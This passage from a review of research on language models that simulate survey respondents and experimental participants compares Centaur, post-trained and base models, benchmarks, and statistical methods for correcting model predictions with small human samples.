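With 25 people's answers to each question, the trees did worse than always guessing the most common answer. They needed answers from about 200 people to match a model prompted with the interview alone (69.4%), and from more than 800 to match one prompted with the interview and the survey answers. This survey's questions are closely related to one another, and a prompt replaces fewer human answers where the record is less relevant.

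The fine-tuned language model's advantage over the trees probably comes from the interviews. With demographics alone, the two scored 62.2% and 62.1%. The trees can't take text as input, so the researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers that summarised its meaning, but with these the trees reached only 61.6%. Adding the numbers to the survey answers didn't help. A language model can pick out the one remark in a two-hour interview that matters for a question, and this kind of summary apparently loses such details.

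### Correcting the model's answers

Methods that combine a small human sample with many model answers usually estimate an average, such as a population mean or a treatment effect. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, also tried to correct predictions for individuals.

Jiang and Liu ask eight language models the same question about the same person, described only by demographic facts. They then train a separate neural network to predict the person's actual answer from the models' eight answers, a numerical representation of the question and another of the person. They argue that the network should receive all eight answers and not just their average, because disagreement between the models may be informative. They prove that an ideal predictor does at least as well with all eight answers as with the average, since it could compute the average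 from them. The proof doesn't cover a real network trained on limited data.

They tested the method on 166,710 answers from Twin-2K-500, training on a random 80% and predicting the rest.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer, uncorrected | 0.764 | 0.285 |
| Network with no language model's answer | 0.818 | 0.155 |
| Network with GPT-4o's answer | 0.835 | 0.245 |
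| Network with the average of eight models' answers | 0.840 | 0.294 |
| Network with all eight models' answers | 0.845 | 0.298 |

Accuracy rose by 8.1 percentage points from the first row to the last. But the network gained 5.4 of those points without any language model, by learning from other people's answers to the same questions. A random split puts nearly every question in both the training and the test data, so the network can learn roughly each question's average answer. Jiang and Liu don't report how accurate that average would be as a prediction.

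The correction hardly improved the model's ability to tell people apart. The correlation rose from 0.285 to 0.298, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. With GPT-4o's answer alone, the correction raised accuracy but lowered the correlation. The network probably pulled its predictions towards the average. Rounding them to whole answers before computing the correlation would then have erased many small differences between people.

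The results look better on OpinionQA, a collection of questions from Pew Research Center surveys, where the correlation rose from 0.158 to 0.465. Again, most of the rise didn't depend on a language model, since the network reached 0.390 without one. The test data also contained only about five answers per question, and a correlation over five people is very unreliable.

The paper's most striking figure, a 71% reduction in individual error, comes from a set of school mathematics questions called EEDI. The "individuals" are nine groups, each made up of pupils of the same gender, age and entitlement to extra school funding. The target is each group's average answer, so the result does not measure how well the method predicts a particular pupil. The network without any language model did almost as well.

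### How far the training carries over

Across these studies, training helped most when the training data included other people's answers to the target question and the person's record was relevant to it, but those conditions don't guarantee improvement. The 500 personas that Toubia and colleagues used probably came with answers to the target questions. If so, GPT-4.1-mini had both advantages on at least the policy questions, and its predictions still got worse. Jiang and Liu also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same Twin-2K-500 answers as their network. It matched 53.9% of the test answers, while the network without a language model matched 64.2%. Fine-tuning can evidently fail to teach a model even the usual answer to a question it has seen many times.

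The evidence that training doesn't transfer to new questions is weaker than the contrast between the studies suggests, because the successes and failures also differ in their models, records, questions and training methods. Park and colleagues could test transfer directly by leaving 15 of their 150 survey questions out of the training, keeping everything else the same, and then predicting the answers to those 15. If the fine-tuned Qwen still beat the untuned one by about 6 points, it would have learned something general about how people's records relate to their answers, and having seen the target question would matter much less than it now appears to.

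The evidence of transfer would be stronger if a model trained on many experiments beat its untuned version on new experiments with new participants, using a score that removes the item means. Socrates didn't clearly do this, but 170 experiments may be too few to train on. Park and colleagues think a model that generalises well would need broad datasets of human behaviour, and warn that fine-tuning can harm performance on tasks outside the training set.

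The one hint of transfer so far is that the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 recovered more of the person signal in the new studies than the untuned model did, 2.22 points (95% interval 1.60 to 2.84) against 1.55 (0.98 to 2.05), though the intervals overlap. A model could learn about people's habit of giving high or low answers from one set of questions and apply it to another. But even a model that learned this habit perfectly would explain only about 13% of the variance in people's deviations in the new studies, because most of the stable differences between people are specific to the question.

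## What large datasets of experimental choices show about human-likeness

Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys, in which people answer each question once or twice. Psychology experiments often record hundreds of choices by the same person, and researchers have begun to pool these records. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. They used it to train the language model Centaur, which Peng and colleagues later tried as a digital twin with little success. Many of the same researchers also produced Psych-201, which has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

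A model that predicts millions of human choices well is human-like in at least one sense. It is harder to tell whether the model can also predict a particular person's choices, because its prompt contains so much besides information about that person.

### An experiment written out as text

Both datasets contain a transcript of each participant's session, with the instructions first and then everything the person saw and did, in order. Binz and colleagues give an example from Psych-201 in which the participant has to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't.

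| Word on the screen | Key the participant pressed |
|---|---|
| descentmajor | R |
| bunkpunk | R |
| seaplane | R |
| bloodshed | E |
| westscheme | R |

"Seaplane" is a real word, so the participant made a mistake.

To score a model, the researchers average the negative log-likelihoods of the keys the person pressed, each given the preceding transcript. Suppose a person choosing between two keys presses the correct one four times and the wrong one once. A model that gives the correct key a probability of 0.95 every time has a loss of 0.05 nats on each correct response and 3.00 on the mistake, for an average of 0.64. A model that gives the correct key 0.80 every time averages 0.50, because its loss on the mistake is smaller.

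The prompt always contains the person's actual earlier responses, even where the model predicted something else. When the model predicts the response to "bloodshed", the person's mistake on "seaplane" is already in the prompt. Psych-201 averages about 125 responses per participant and Psych-101 averages 178, so the model makes most of its predictions with a substantial record of the same person's behaviour in the same task.

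### How well Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They left the original weights unchanged and trained added weights, equal to 0.15% of the model's size, so that the model would assign higher probability to the human responses in Psych-101. They trained it on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on data from the rest.

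The baselines were the untrained Llama and a collection of cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists have written for particular kinds of task. One formula might describe how quickly people change their minds about a slot machine after it stops paying out. The table gives average negative log-likelihoods, so lower values mean better predictions.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
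|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur's score corresponds to assigning a typical probability of 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

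But the cognitive models were at a disadvantage in predicting individuals. The researchers fitted one set of parameters for all participants, so each model applied the same risk preference to cautious and reckless gamblers. Centaur's prompt included the gambler's earlier choices, so its predictions could adjust to them. Researchers could fit each cognitive model to a person's first choices and compare its predictions of the remaining ones with Centaur's. This would show how much of Centaur's lead comes from adjusting to the person and how much from a better account of the task.

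Predicting new people's choices in a familiar experiment doesn't require a large model, but predicting behaviour in a new experiment is evidently much harder. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models on Psych-101 and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, the models differed much more, and larger ones did better. Only three of the fourteen did better on these experiments than a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not been trained on Psych-101.

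### Where a good prediction can come from

Suppose people choose between two slot machines over and over. A model could predict a person's next choice from the structure of the task, such as which machine has been paying out. It could also use the population's choice rates, if most people favour the machine on the left, or a habit that people share, such as repeating their last choice. Or it could work out that person's own strategy.

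Predicting from a habit that people share is easy to mistake for knowledge of a particular person. For example, if Anna repeats her last choice 95% of the time and Ben repeats his 65% of the time, their average is 80%.

| Prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50% for each machine | 0.693 |
| 80% for a repeat, whoever is playing | 0.500 |
| 95% for a repeat by Anna, 65% for a repeat by Ben | 0.423 |

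About 70% of the total improvement comes from a rule that applies to everyone. But a model that uses only this rule will still make different predictions for Anna and Ben whenever their last choices differ, and it will predict their choices much better with their transcripts than without them.

Swapping histories can separate a shared habit from a personal one. The researcher keeps Anna's last choice in the prompt, replaces her earlier choices with Ben's, and does the reverse for Ben. A model that predicts everyone will repeat their last choice 80% of the time still scores 0.500. A model that had estimated each person's own rate now predicts that Anna will behave like Ben, and its score worsens from 0.423 to 0.772, which is worse than guessing. In a real experiment, the two people should also have faced the same options and payouts, because otherwise the swap would change the model's information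 about the task as well as about the person.

When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o another person's interview, its advantage over demographics disappeared. The same comparison on Psych-201 would show how much of a model's score depends on having the right person's history.

### Taking the transcript apart

Some of Centaur's critics suspected that it exploited patterns in the sequence of choices and ignored the task. Oh and Gobet describe two 2025 studies that raised this concern, each covering four experiments. Xie and Zhu found that a model could predict well from choice history alone, and Liu and Ding found that removing the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly.

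Oh and Gobet extended these tests to 27 experiments, using eight of their own smaller models. They measured how much of each model's improvement over chance survived when they removed parts of the prompt:

retention = (chance score − score with the reduced prompt) ÷ (chance score − score with the full prompt)

With two options, the chance score is 0.693. If a model scores 0.493 with the full prompt and 0.523 with a reduced one, it retains 85% of its improvement over chance (0.170 ÷ 0.200).

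| Prompt | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Without the task instructions | 0.84 |
| With what people saw and won replaced by vague placeholders | −0.12 |
| Choices alone, with a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. One likely reason is that the trials themselves show how the task works. But predictions became worse than chance when the prompt left out both which shape had appeared and how many points the person had won. Past choices alone were enough to predict the next choice in the two sequential tasks where Xie and Zhu had reported this, but not on average across tasks.

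This is good evidence that the models use the content of the task, but weaker evidence about how much information the choices contain, because the models had never seen such stripped-down transcripts in training. A score below chance means a model was confidently wrong, which can happen with an unfamiliar prompt, even one that contains useful information. Training a new model on choice histories alone would be a fairer test of what can be predicted from them.

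The opposite test removes the history and keeps the current question. Centaur was tested this way on choices between gambles and on choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. When it predicted each response in isolation, it did about as well as the cognitive models and achieved roughly half of what the estimated noise ceiling allowed. With the full transcript, it exceeded that ceiling, which was possible because the estimate ignored patterns that run through a session. The earlier trials therefore improved its predictions a lot. Earlier choices between sooner and later sums reveal how patient someone is, so part of the improvement on that task probably comes from information about the person, but the size of that part can't be known without a swap.

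Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets of objects were independent of one another, so their order should not matter, and shuffling them barely changed the trained models' predictions. In the other, shuffling did affect the predictions, as it should, because each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer. The first result fits a model that has learned the structure of the task, but it would also fit one that ignored the earlier trials entirely, so it can't show whether the model had learned anything about how a particular person judges similarity.

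In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) focused on the two-step task, one of the experiments behind the claims for Centaur. Participants choose a spaceship, which usually but not always flies to a particular planet, and then look for treasure there. The team described the task's structure to other language models without training them on human choices in it. These models fitted the human data nearly as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. For this task at least, general knowledge and an explanation of the rules seem to provide most of what Centaur gained from its training.

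In the usual test, the model predicts each choice from a transcript of the person's actual earlier choices, so its mistakes don't carry over into later predictions. If it has to continue from its own choices instead, small errors can build up. For example, a model that relied too heavily on repetition might get stuck on one slot machine. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play whole sessions this way and compared the results with human sessions. In a task with two slot machines, Centaur earned about as much as people did and had a similar tendency to try the machine it had less information about.

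In the two-step task, some people return to a spaceship that led to treasure, while others also consider which planet it usually reaches. Centaur's simulated sessions included both strategies and mixtures of the two. Simulating whole sessions is a harder test than predicting one choice at a time, and the result shows that Centaur reproduces a range of players, not just an average one. But none of the simulated players corresponds to a real participant, so the result concerns distributional fidelity. To test individual fidelity, a researcher could give the model someone's first 50 choices, let it play the rest of the session, and check whether its strategy matches the one that person used in the rest of theirs.

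### Post-training makes the fit worse

Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test which kinds of language model predict human choices best. They compared base models from three open families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) with their post-trained versions, using data from participants set aside for testing. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

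| Type of post-training | Average loss of fit (d) |
|---|---|
| To follow instructions | 0.11 |
| To reason step by step | 0.14 |
| To process images | 0.07 |

The base model did better in almost every comparison, but the differences are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means the base model's average score is better than only about 54% of the post-trained model's scores.

The gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen. For models trained to follow instructions, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the growing gap doesn't mean that progress in general makes models less human-like.

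Many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one answer, but this overconfidence does not fully explain why they predict people's choices less well than base models. Binz and colleagues also counted how often each model's most likely response was the one the person gave. The post-trained models still did worse on this count, which ignores confidence. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers makes models lose the base model's ability to predict human errors. The largest losses were in reasoning and in language tasks such as the one with "seaplane", which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

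Post-training on human choices can improve a model's fit to them. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on Psych-201 experiments that were not in its training data, and it fitted them better than its base model did (average d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). This is their best evidence that Centaur learned more than the regularities of the 160 experiments it was trained on. The size of the gain is uncertain, but it is larger than the losses from ordinary post-training.

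### When post-trained models win

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round. In another, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whatever the quality of the product. The researchers correlated each model's probability for a choice, such as accepting an offer, with what the person did. The correlation was stronger for the base model in 213 of 235 comparisons.

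Prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models beat post-trained models by about five to one, whether both received plain text or the chat format that only the post-trained models had learned.

In three of the four kinds of game, the researchers could separate the first round from the later ones, and the result for the first round was the opposite.

| Game | Round 1: base wins – post-trained wins | Later rounds: base wins – post-trained wins |
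|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiating a price | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 23–30 | 31–8 |

Post-trained models also predicted choices better than base models in 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves a model towards how people ought to behave. That makes its predictions more accurate when people do behave that way, as they often do in a simple game, but less accurate once people start to retaliate or return favours. In the one-off games, the post-trained models' predictions were indeed closer to the game-theoretic solution, with an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28 for base models.

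Another possibility is that base models are better at continuing a pattern in a long text. The results can't rule this out, because the first round differs from the later ones both in how people behave and in how much history the prompt contains. The researchers leave open which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

The lottery result can be consistent with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training lowers fit in every kind of task, because the two teams used different scores. For lotteries and one-off games, Shapira and colleagues correlated the model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each option. Suppose 60%, 70% and 80% of people choose the first option in three problems, and a model gives it probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The correlation is almost perfect, but on all three problems the negative log-likelihood is worse than if the model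 had given each option 0.50. Post-training could therefore improve the correlation while worsening the negative log-likelihood.

Neither study measures how well a model predicts a particular person's choices. The correlations in the repeated games combine decisions by different people in different situations, and a model can score well by predicting the most common response, such as accepting a generous offer. The studies do show that base and post-trained models perform differently, and that which one does better depends on whether the prompt includes a history of play.

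### Personal details on top of a transcript

Binz and colleagues also tested whether their interview-style personas improve predictions. Besides basic demographics, the personas included a clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores where available. The personas made almost no difference, with effects ranging from a slight loss (d = −0.02) to a slight gain (d = 0.02). The result was the same in experiments on child development, where behaviour is known to change with age. Binz and colleagues conclude that personas don't improve predictions of individuals.

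That conclusion is too broad, because the details were tested alongside the person's own earlier responses. A ten-year-old's first 30 choices in a learning task may already show how a ten-year-old plays, in which case stating the age adds nothing to the prediction.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose half of all people prefer machine A, half prefer machine B, and everyone chooses their preferred machine 90% of the time. A questionnaire correctly identifies the preference of 80% of people, which would make it an excellent persona. An ideal predictor uses the questionnaire and all earlier choices.

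| Choice | Score without the questionnaire | Score with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.693 | 0.573 | 0.120 |
| Second | 0.471 | 0.442 | 0.030 |

One observed choice removes three quarters of the questionnaire's value for the next prediction. The total gain over a session cannot exceed 0.193 nats, which is all the information the questionnaire contains about the preference. Averaged over 125 choices, the gain is less than 0.002 nats per choice, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that an excellent questionnaire was useless.

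The calculation doesn't establish how useful the real details were, because real language models are not ideal predictors and some sessions in Psych-201 are short. It does show that averaging over whole sessions is a poor way to measure their usefulness. The finding supports the narrower claim that a few facts about a person add almost nothing once a model has that person's earlier choices on the same task. People who write personas usually have no record of such choices.

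Scoring only the first response of each session would test the more common use of personas. Personas might still add little, since demographics alone also added little in Park and colleagues' survey. But a null result on first responses would be much stronger evidence against personas than the present null result.

### Separate rankings for groups and individuals

If training on experiments taught a model about particular people, Centaur should do well on tests that score predictions of individuals. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games, a personality questionnaire and questions about behavioural science. It ranked them separately by how well they predicted individuals and by how well their predictions matched the distribution of human answers.

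| Model | Rank on individuals | Rank on distributions | Spread of predictions, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 0.93 |

Centaur came second on distributions and third from last on individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.6 Sol showed the reverse pattern. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both, so there is no fixed trade-off.

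The individual ranking includes some tasks that don't involve predicting people, such as economics olympiad questions. Centaur answered 38% of those correctly, and the best models answered 96%. But Centaur ranked only 15th to 17th even on the five tasks that asked what a particular person would do next or how they would answer a question.

Part of the reason may be the spread of Centaur's answers. As with the fine-tuned twins, a realistic spread increases the error of a predictor that can only weakly tell people apart. Suppose that Centaur and Claude Opus 5 both had the right average answers, and that their predicted deviations from those averages had a correlation of 0.3 with people's actual deviations. With the spreads in the table, Centaur's squared error would be 1.31 times that of the item mean, and Claude's would be 0.96 times. Claude would rank far higher even though both models were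 equally good at telling people apart. Huang and colleagues score most individual predictions by average error or exact agreement, so their ranking can't separate this effect from a real difference in that ability. Correlations across people would separate the two.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on about 650,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers. The match with human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, but individual predictions improved by only 4% to 12%. Huang and colleagues emphasise that both can improve together, but training on this broad collection of behaviour mainly taught the models what populations do.

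Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, left individuals out altogether. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys, and asks a model to predict what share of a group chose each option. The score is based on total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move for two distributions to match:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the human shares ÷ distance of equal shares from the human shares)

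If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, equal shares are 20 points away. A model that predicts 60% yes is 10 points away and scores 50, while one that predicts 90% yes scores 0. (In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people are evenly split.)

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Post-training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of post-training, which helps models interpret the prompt more accurately but also concentrates their predictions on fewer options.

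Among larger models, the post-trained versions beat the base models overall, which seems to contradict the results from Psych-201. However, Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to write out percentages, whereas they read the base models' probabilities directly. Using the method that suits each type is sensible for comparing the models at their best, but it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. A model may describe a population's answers well and still assign poor probabilities to the next response in a transcript.

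### Prediction and explanation

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of how the mind works. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that it is a model of behaviour and doesn't propose any mechanism of thought. They point out that no serious theory of memory allows an event to become easier to recall as time passes. But Centaur would probably learn to predict that pattern if researchers trained it on invented data that showed it. If a model can fit any data, its success with human data can't explain why people behave as they do.

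In an earlier study, people predicted moves in economic games well when other people had made them, but poorly when an artificial player with similar overall statistics had. Centaur showed the same pattern in one of its original tests, with an accuracy of 64% for human moves and 35% for artificial ones. So the trained model doesn't predict all behaviour equally well. But this test doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection, which is about what the same method could learn from other data.

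Orr and colleagues also note that people and Centaur did not do quite the same task. In one experiment, participants had to press a key as fast as possible when they saw one colour and do nothing when they saw another. Centaur read sentences reporting which colour appeared and how many milliseconds the person took. Nobody has shown that people would respond in the same way to the written version. The difference matters much more for claims about how the mind works than for predicting what people do in the original task.

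Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to credit a model with human thought processes because its output matches people's. For better evidence, Shah and colleagues recommend separately testing the conditions in which rival theories disagree. Psychologists usually design an experiment around a few such conditions, and a model can fit the data well overall while failing in them. Shah and colleagues also recommend comparing models that differ in a single feature to find out which features the match depends on.

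Good prediction can still help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues used Centaur for this in an experiment where people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of these, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that combines the two rules fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, gives an explicit account of how people might be deciding. The team had used Centaur to estimate how much was left to explain, a use that Oh and Gobet also recommend for such models.

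No one has yet done anything comparable for differences between people, and the datasets make it difficult because, as Oh and Gobet point out, each participant in Psych-101 and Psych-201 appears in only one experiment. A model may adapt to a person who takes risks with slot machines, but the data can't show whether it has learned something lasting about that person or only how they are behaving in that session. Twenty-five million responses can't settle this, and neither can more participants, if each person does only one experiment. Telling the two apart would require the same people to complete several different tasks, ideally more than once, and a model to predict their choices in one task from their behaviour in the others.

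## Matching the test to the claim and reporting it

The evidence a test must provide depends on how someone plans to use the simulated answers. A pollster who wants a national average, for example, doesn't need a model that can tell one gambler's habits from another's. People make at least six different claims about what simulated answers can do.

| Claim about the model | Evidence the claim needs | A result that falls short |
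|---|---|---|
| It estimates a population average | averages close to people's, on the kinds of question it will face | a match on a few questions that pollsters ask every week |
| It reproduces a distribution | similar shares for every option, in each group the results describe | matching averages |
| It reproduces relations between variables | similar correlations or regression coefficients in human and simulated data | matching distributions, one variable at a time |
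| It predicts a treatment effect | the right direction and size of the difference between randomised conditions, in experiments new to the model | realistic answers within one condition |
| It ranks people | a clearly positive correlation across people within each item | high accuracy |
| It can stand in for one named person | small errors on that person's own answers to new questions | good average results over many people |

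*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), by Hullman and colleagues, describes several common checks that don't supply any of this evidence. Researchers ask human judges whether they can tell a model's text from a person's, compare a model's choices with the predictions of economic theory, or examine the reasons the model gives for its answers. A model can pass all these checks without matching anyone's answers. Agreement with theory can even count against the model, because real players often give away money that a purely selfish player would keep.

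### When errors cancel and when they don't

The best argument for ignoring accuracy about individuals is that a model's errors about different people can cancel out. Suppose its errors in predicting people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated from one person to the next. Over 1,000 people, the predicted average will typically be off by only 2 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.06 points. A firm choosing between two slogans by their average ratings would gain almost nothing from better individual predictions.

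A model's errors often point in the same direction, and then adding more simulated people barely helps. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, but the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. If the errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 2.2. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Testing it only on presidential approval would have made it seem far more reliable than it was.

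The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested whether survey data generated with digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Synthetic samples may therefore be wrong about populations as well as individuals, which weakens the common defence that errors about individuals are acceptable as long as the population estimates are right.

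Synthetic samples have done better in other tests. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, describes research led by the London School of Economics and New York University in which one company's synthetic audience gave results close to those of human samples from seven online services, with 7,755 British participants in total. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares predictions with actual votes in 14 races. The synthetic data had a root mean squared error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight, which also published the test by Morris and colleagues, sells access to human respondents, and Pew's own work depends on polling people, so both have a stake in the results. Still, the mixed results mean that a good match for one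 system, country and set of questions is weak evidence about another.

Errors can also cancel between groups. If a model puts support for a policy 10 points too high among Democrats and 10 points too low among Republicans, the overall figure will be right in a population with equal numbers of each. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an early test on familiar political questions in which the overall figures were within 4 points of the human ones, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

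A researcher can compare subgroup estimates with a simple baseline that gives every group the whole survey's average answer. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that their subgroup estimates were less accurate than this baseline. The estimates were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, than for other groups. The models shrank the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, so a researcher can't correct the estimates with one rule, such as halving every difference.

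### Relations between variables

A researcher who wants to know whether richer people trust strangers more could be misled by a simulated sample that has the right distributions of income and trust but the wrong relationship between them. *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes, summarises a 2024 test by Bisbee and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT 3.5 to answer as US survey respondents. When they used its answers to estimate how attitudes relate to people's characteristics, 48% of the regression coefficients were wrong, and some had the opposite sign.

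Individual fidelity isn't strictly necessary if both variables are simulated. The swap predictor from the tasting example gave everyone the wrong answer sheet and still reproduced the relations between foods. Individual fidelity matters much more when a researcher combines simulated answers with real facts about the same people. Suppose a survey recorded everyone's income but not their trust, and a model fills in the missing trust ratings from each person's record. If the model gives richer people higher ratings, the researcher will find that trust rises with income, whether or not it does among the real people. A larger sample will make this result look more certain but won't make it more accurate.

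Simulated answers can also be too consistent with one another. In the questionnaires that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models fill in, the correlations between items were too high, which inflated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether a scale's questions belong together. Someone who tried out a new questionnaire on simulated employees could therefore conclude that its questions measure the same thing when they don't among real employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also warn against using simulated people to check another system for bias, because the simulated data may contain demographic effects that real people don't show. One way to find such effects is to change only a simulated person's sex or age and ask the questions again.

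### Treatment effects

Evidence that models can predict the average results of experiments is stronger than evidence that they can predict individuals. In a *Nature* study described by the Australian university QUT, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4 estimated how hypothetical respondents would answer under each condition, and its predictions correlated strongly with the real results.

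A correlation across experiments shows that a model can predict which treatments have larger effects, but not that the predicted sizes are right. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, by Wang, Hunt and colleagues, compares human and simulated effects in 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. The simulated effect had the same direction as the human effect in seven experiments, the opposite direction in four, and was zero in one. In those seven, it ranged from about an eighth of the human effect to four and a half times as large. Simulated effects like these might help a researcher choose which messages to test first, if the model has done well on similar experiments, but not decide how many participants to recruit.

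### Ranking people and replacing one

Weak individual predictions can be useful to someone who makes many decisions at once. Suppose a firm contacts the 20% of its customers whom a model rates as most interested. If predicted and real interest both follow bell curves, these customers' real interest will average 1.4 × r standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation across people. With r at 0.2, about the level of the twins in Peng and colleagues' new studies, that average is 0.28, compared with 1.4 for a perfect predictor. This gain could still pay off across 100,000 customers if contacting them is cheap.

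The same correlation is almost useless for judging one customer. When r is 0.2, a customer the model rates above average is above average only 56% of the time.

It is harder still to show that a model can stand in for a particular person, because good results across many people don't show that it works for that person. A researcher could test the model on the person's own answers, but would need a lot of them. If the model matches 70% of someone's answers to 40 new questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 84%. For the General Social Survey questions used by Park and colleagues, that range includes both the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer (59%) and the rate at which people matched their own answers two weeks later (80%). The test questions should also resemble the decisions the model will make, because accurate predictions of someone's political attitudes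 are little evidence that it can predict what rent they would accept.

### Correcting an average with a human sample

Researchers can often use a model's answers without assuming that they match people's, by asking a smaller number of people the same questions and using their answers to correct the model's average. Wang and colleagues cite Hullman and colleagues for the view that resemblance alone can't justify a confirmatory claim, and that researchers need to statistically connect predictions to observed human answers.

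Suppose half of a firm's customers would rate a new product 6 and the other half would rate it 2, so the true average is 4. The firm surveys ten customers. By chance, six of them are keen and four are not, which gives an average of 4.4. The firm also has a model's predictions for these ten and for 1,000 other customers, and calculates

corrected average = human average in the sample + (model's average for the others − model's average in the sample)

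All three models in the table predict an average of 5.0 for the other customers, which is 1 point too high.

| Model's predictions | Model's average for the ten | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 for keen customers, 3 for the rest | 5.4 | 4.4 + (5.0 − 5.4) = 4.0 |
| 5 for everyone | 5.0 | 4.4 + (5.0 − 5.0) = 4.4 |
| 7 or 3 at random (here three 7s and seven 3s) | 4.2 | 4.4 + (5.0 − 4.2) = 5.2 |

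The correction removes each model's 1-point bias on average over many samples. But only the first model improves on the ten human answers, because its predictions show that the sample contains too many keen customers. The second model's predictions don't show this, so the firm gets the same average it already had. The third model's predictions have a realistic spread but aren't matched to the right people, so they add noise to the estimate.

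The remedy for such noise is to multiply the bracket by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and the best weight depends on how well the predictions follow individual answers. For an average, with the best weight, the method can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most

r² ÷ (1 + n ÷ N)

where n is the number of people surveyed and N is the number of additional people with predictions. When N is very large, this is close to r², so a researcher needs 1 − r² times as many people for the same precision.

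| Correlation across people | People needed to match a survey of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 960 |
| 0.50 | 750 |
| 0.78, a perfect predictor at Twin-2K-500's level of noise | about 390 |

Generating millions more predictions doesn't remove this limit. For a pollster who wants to use the model to survey fewer people, how well it predicts each person's answers therefore matters, even if the pollster cares only about the average.

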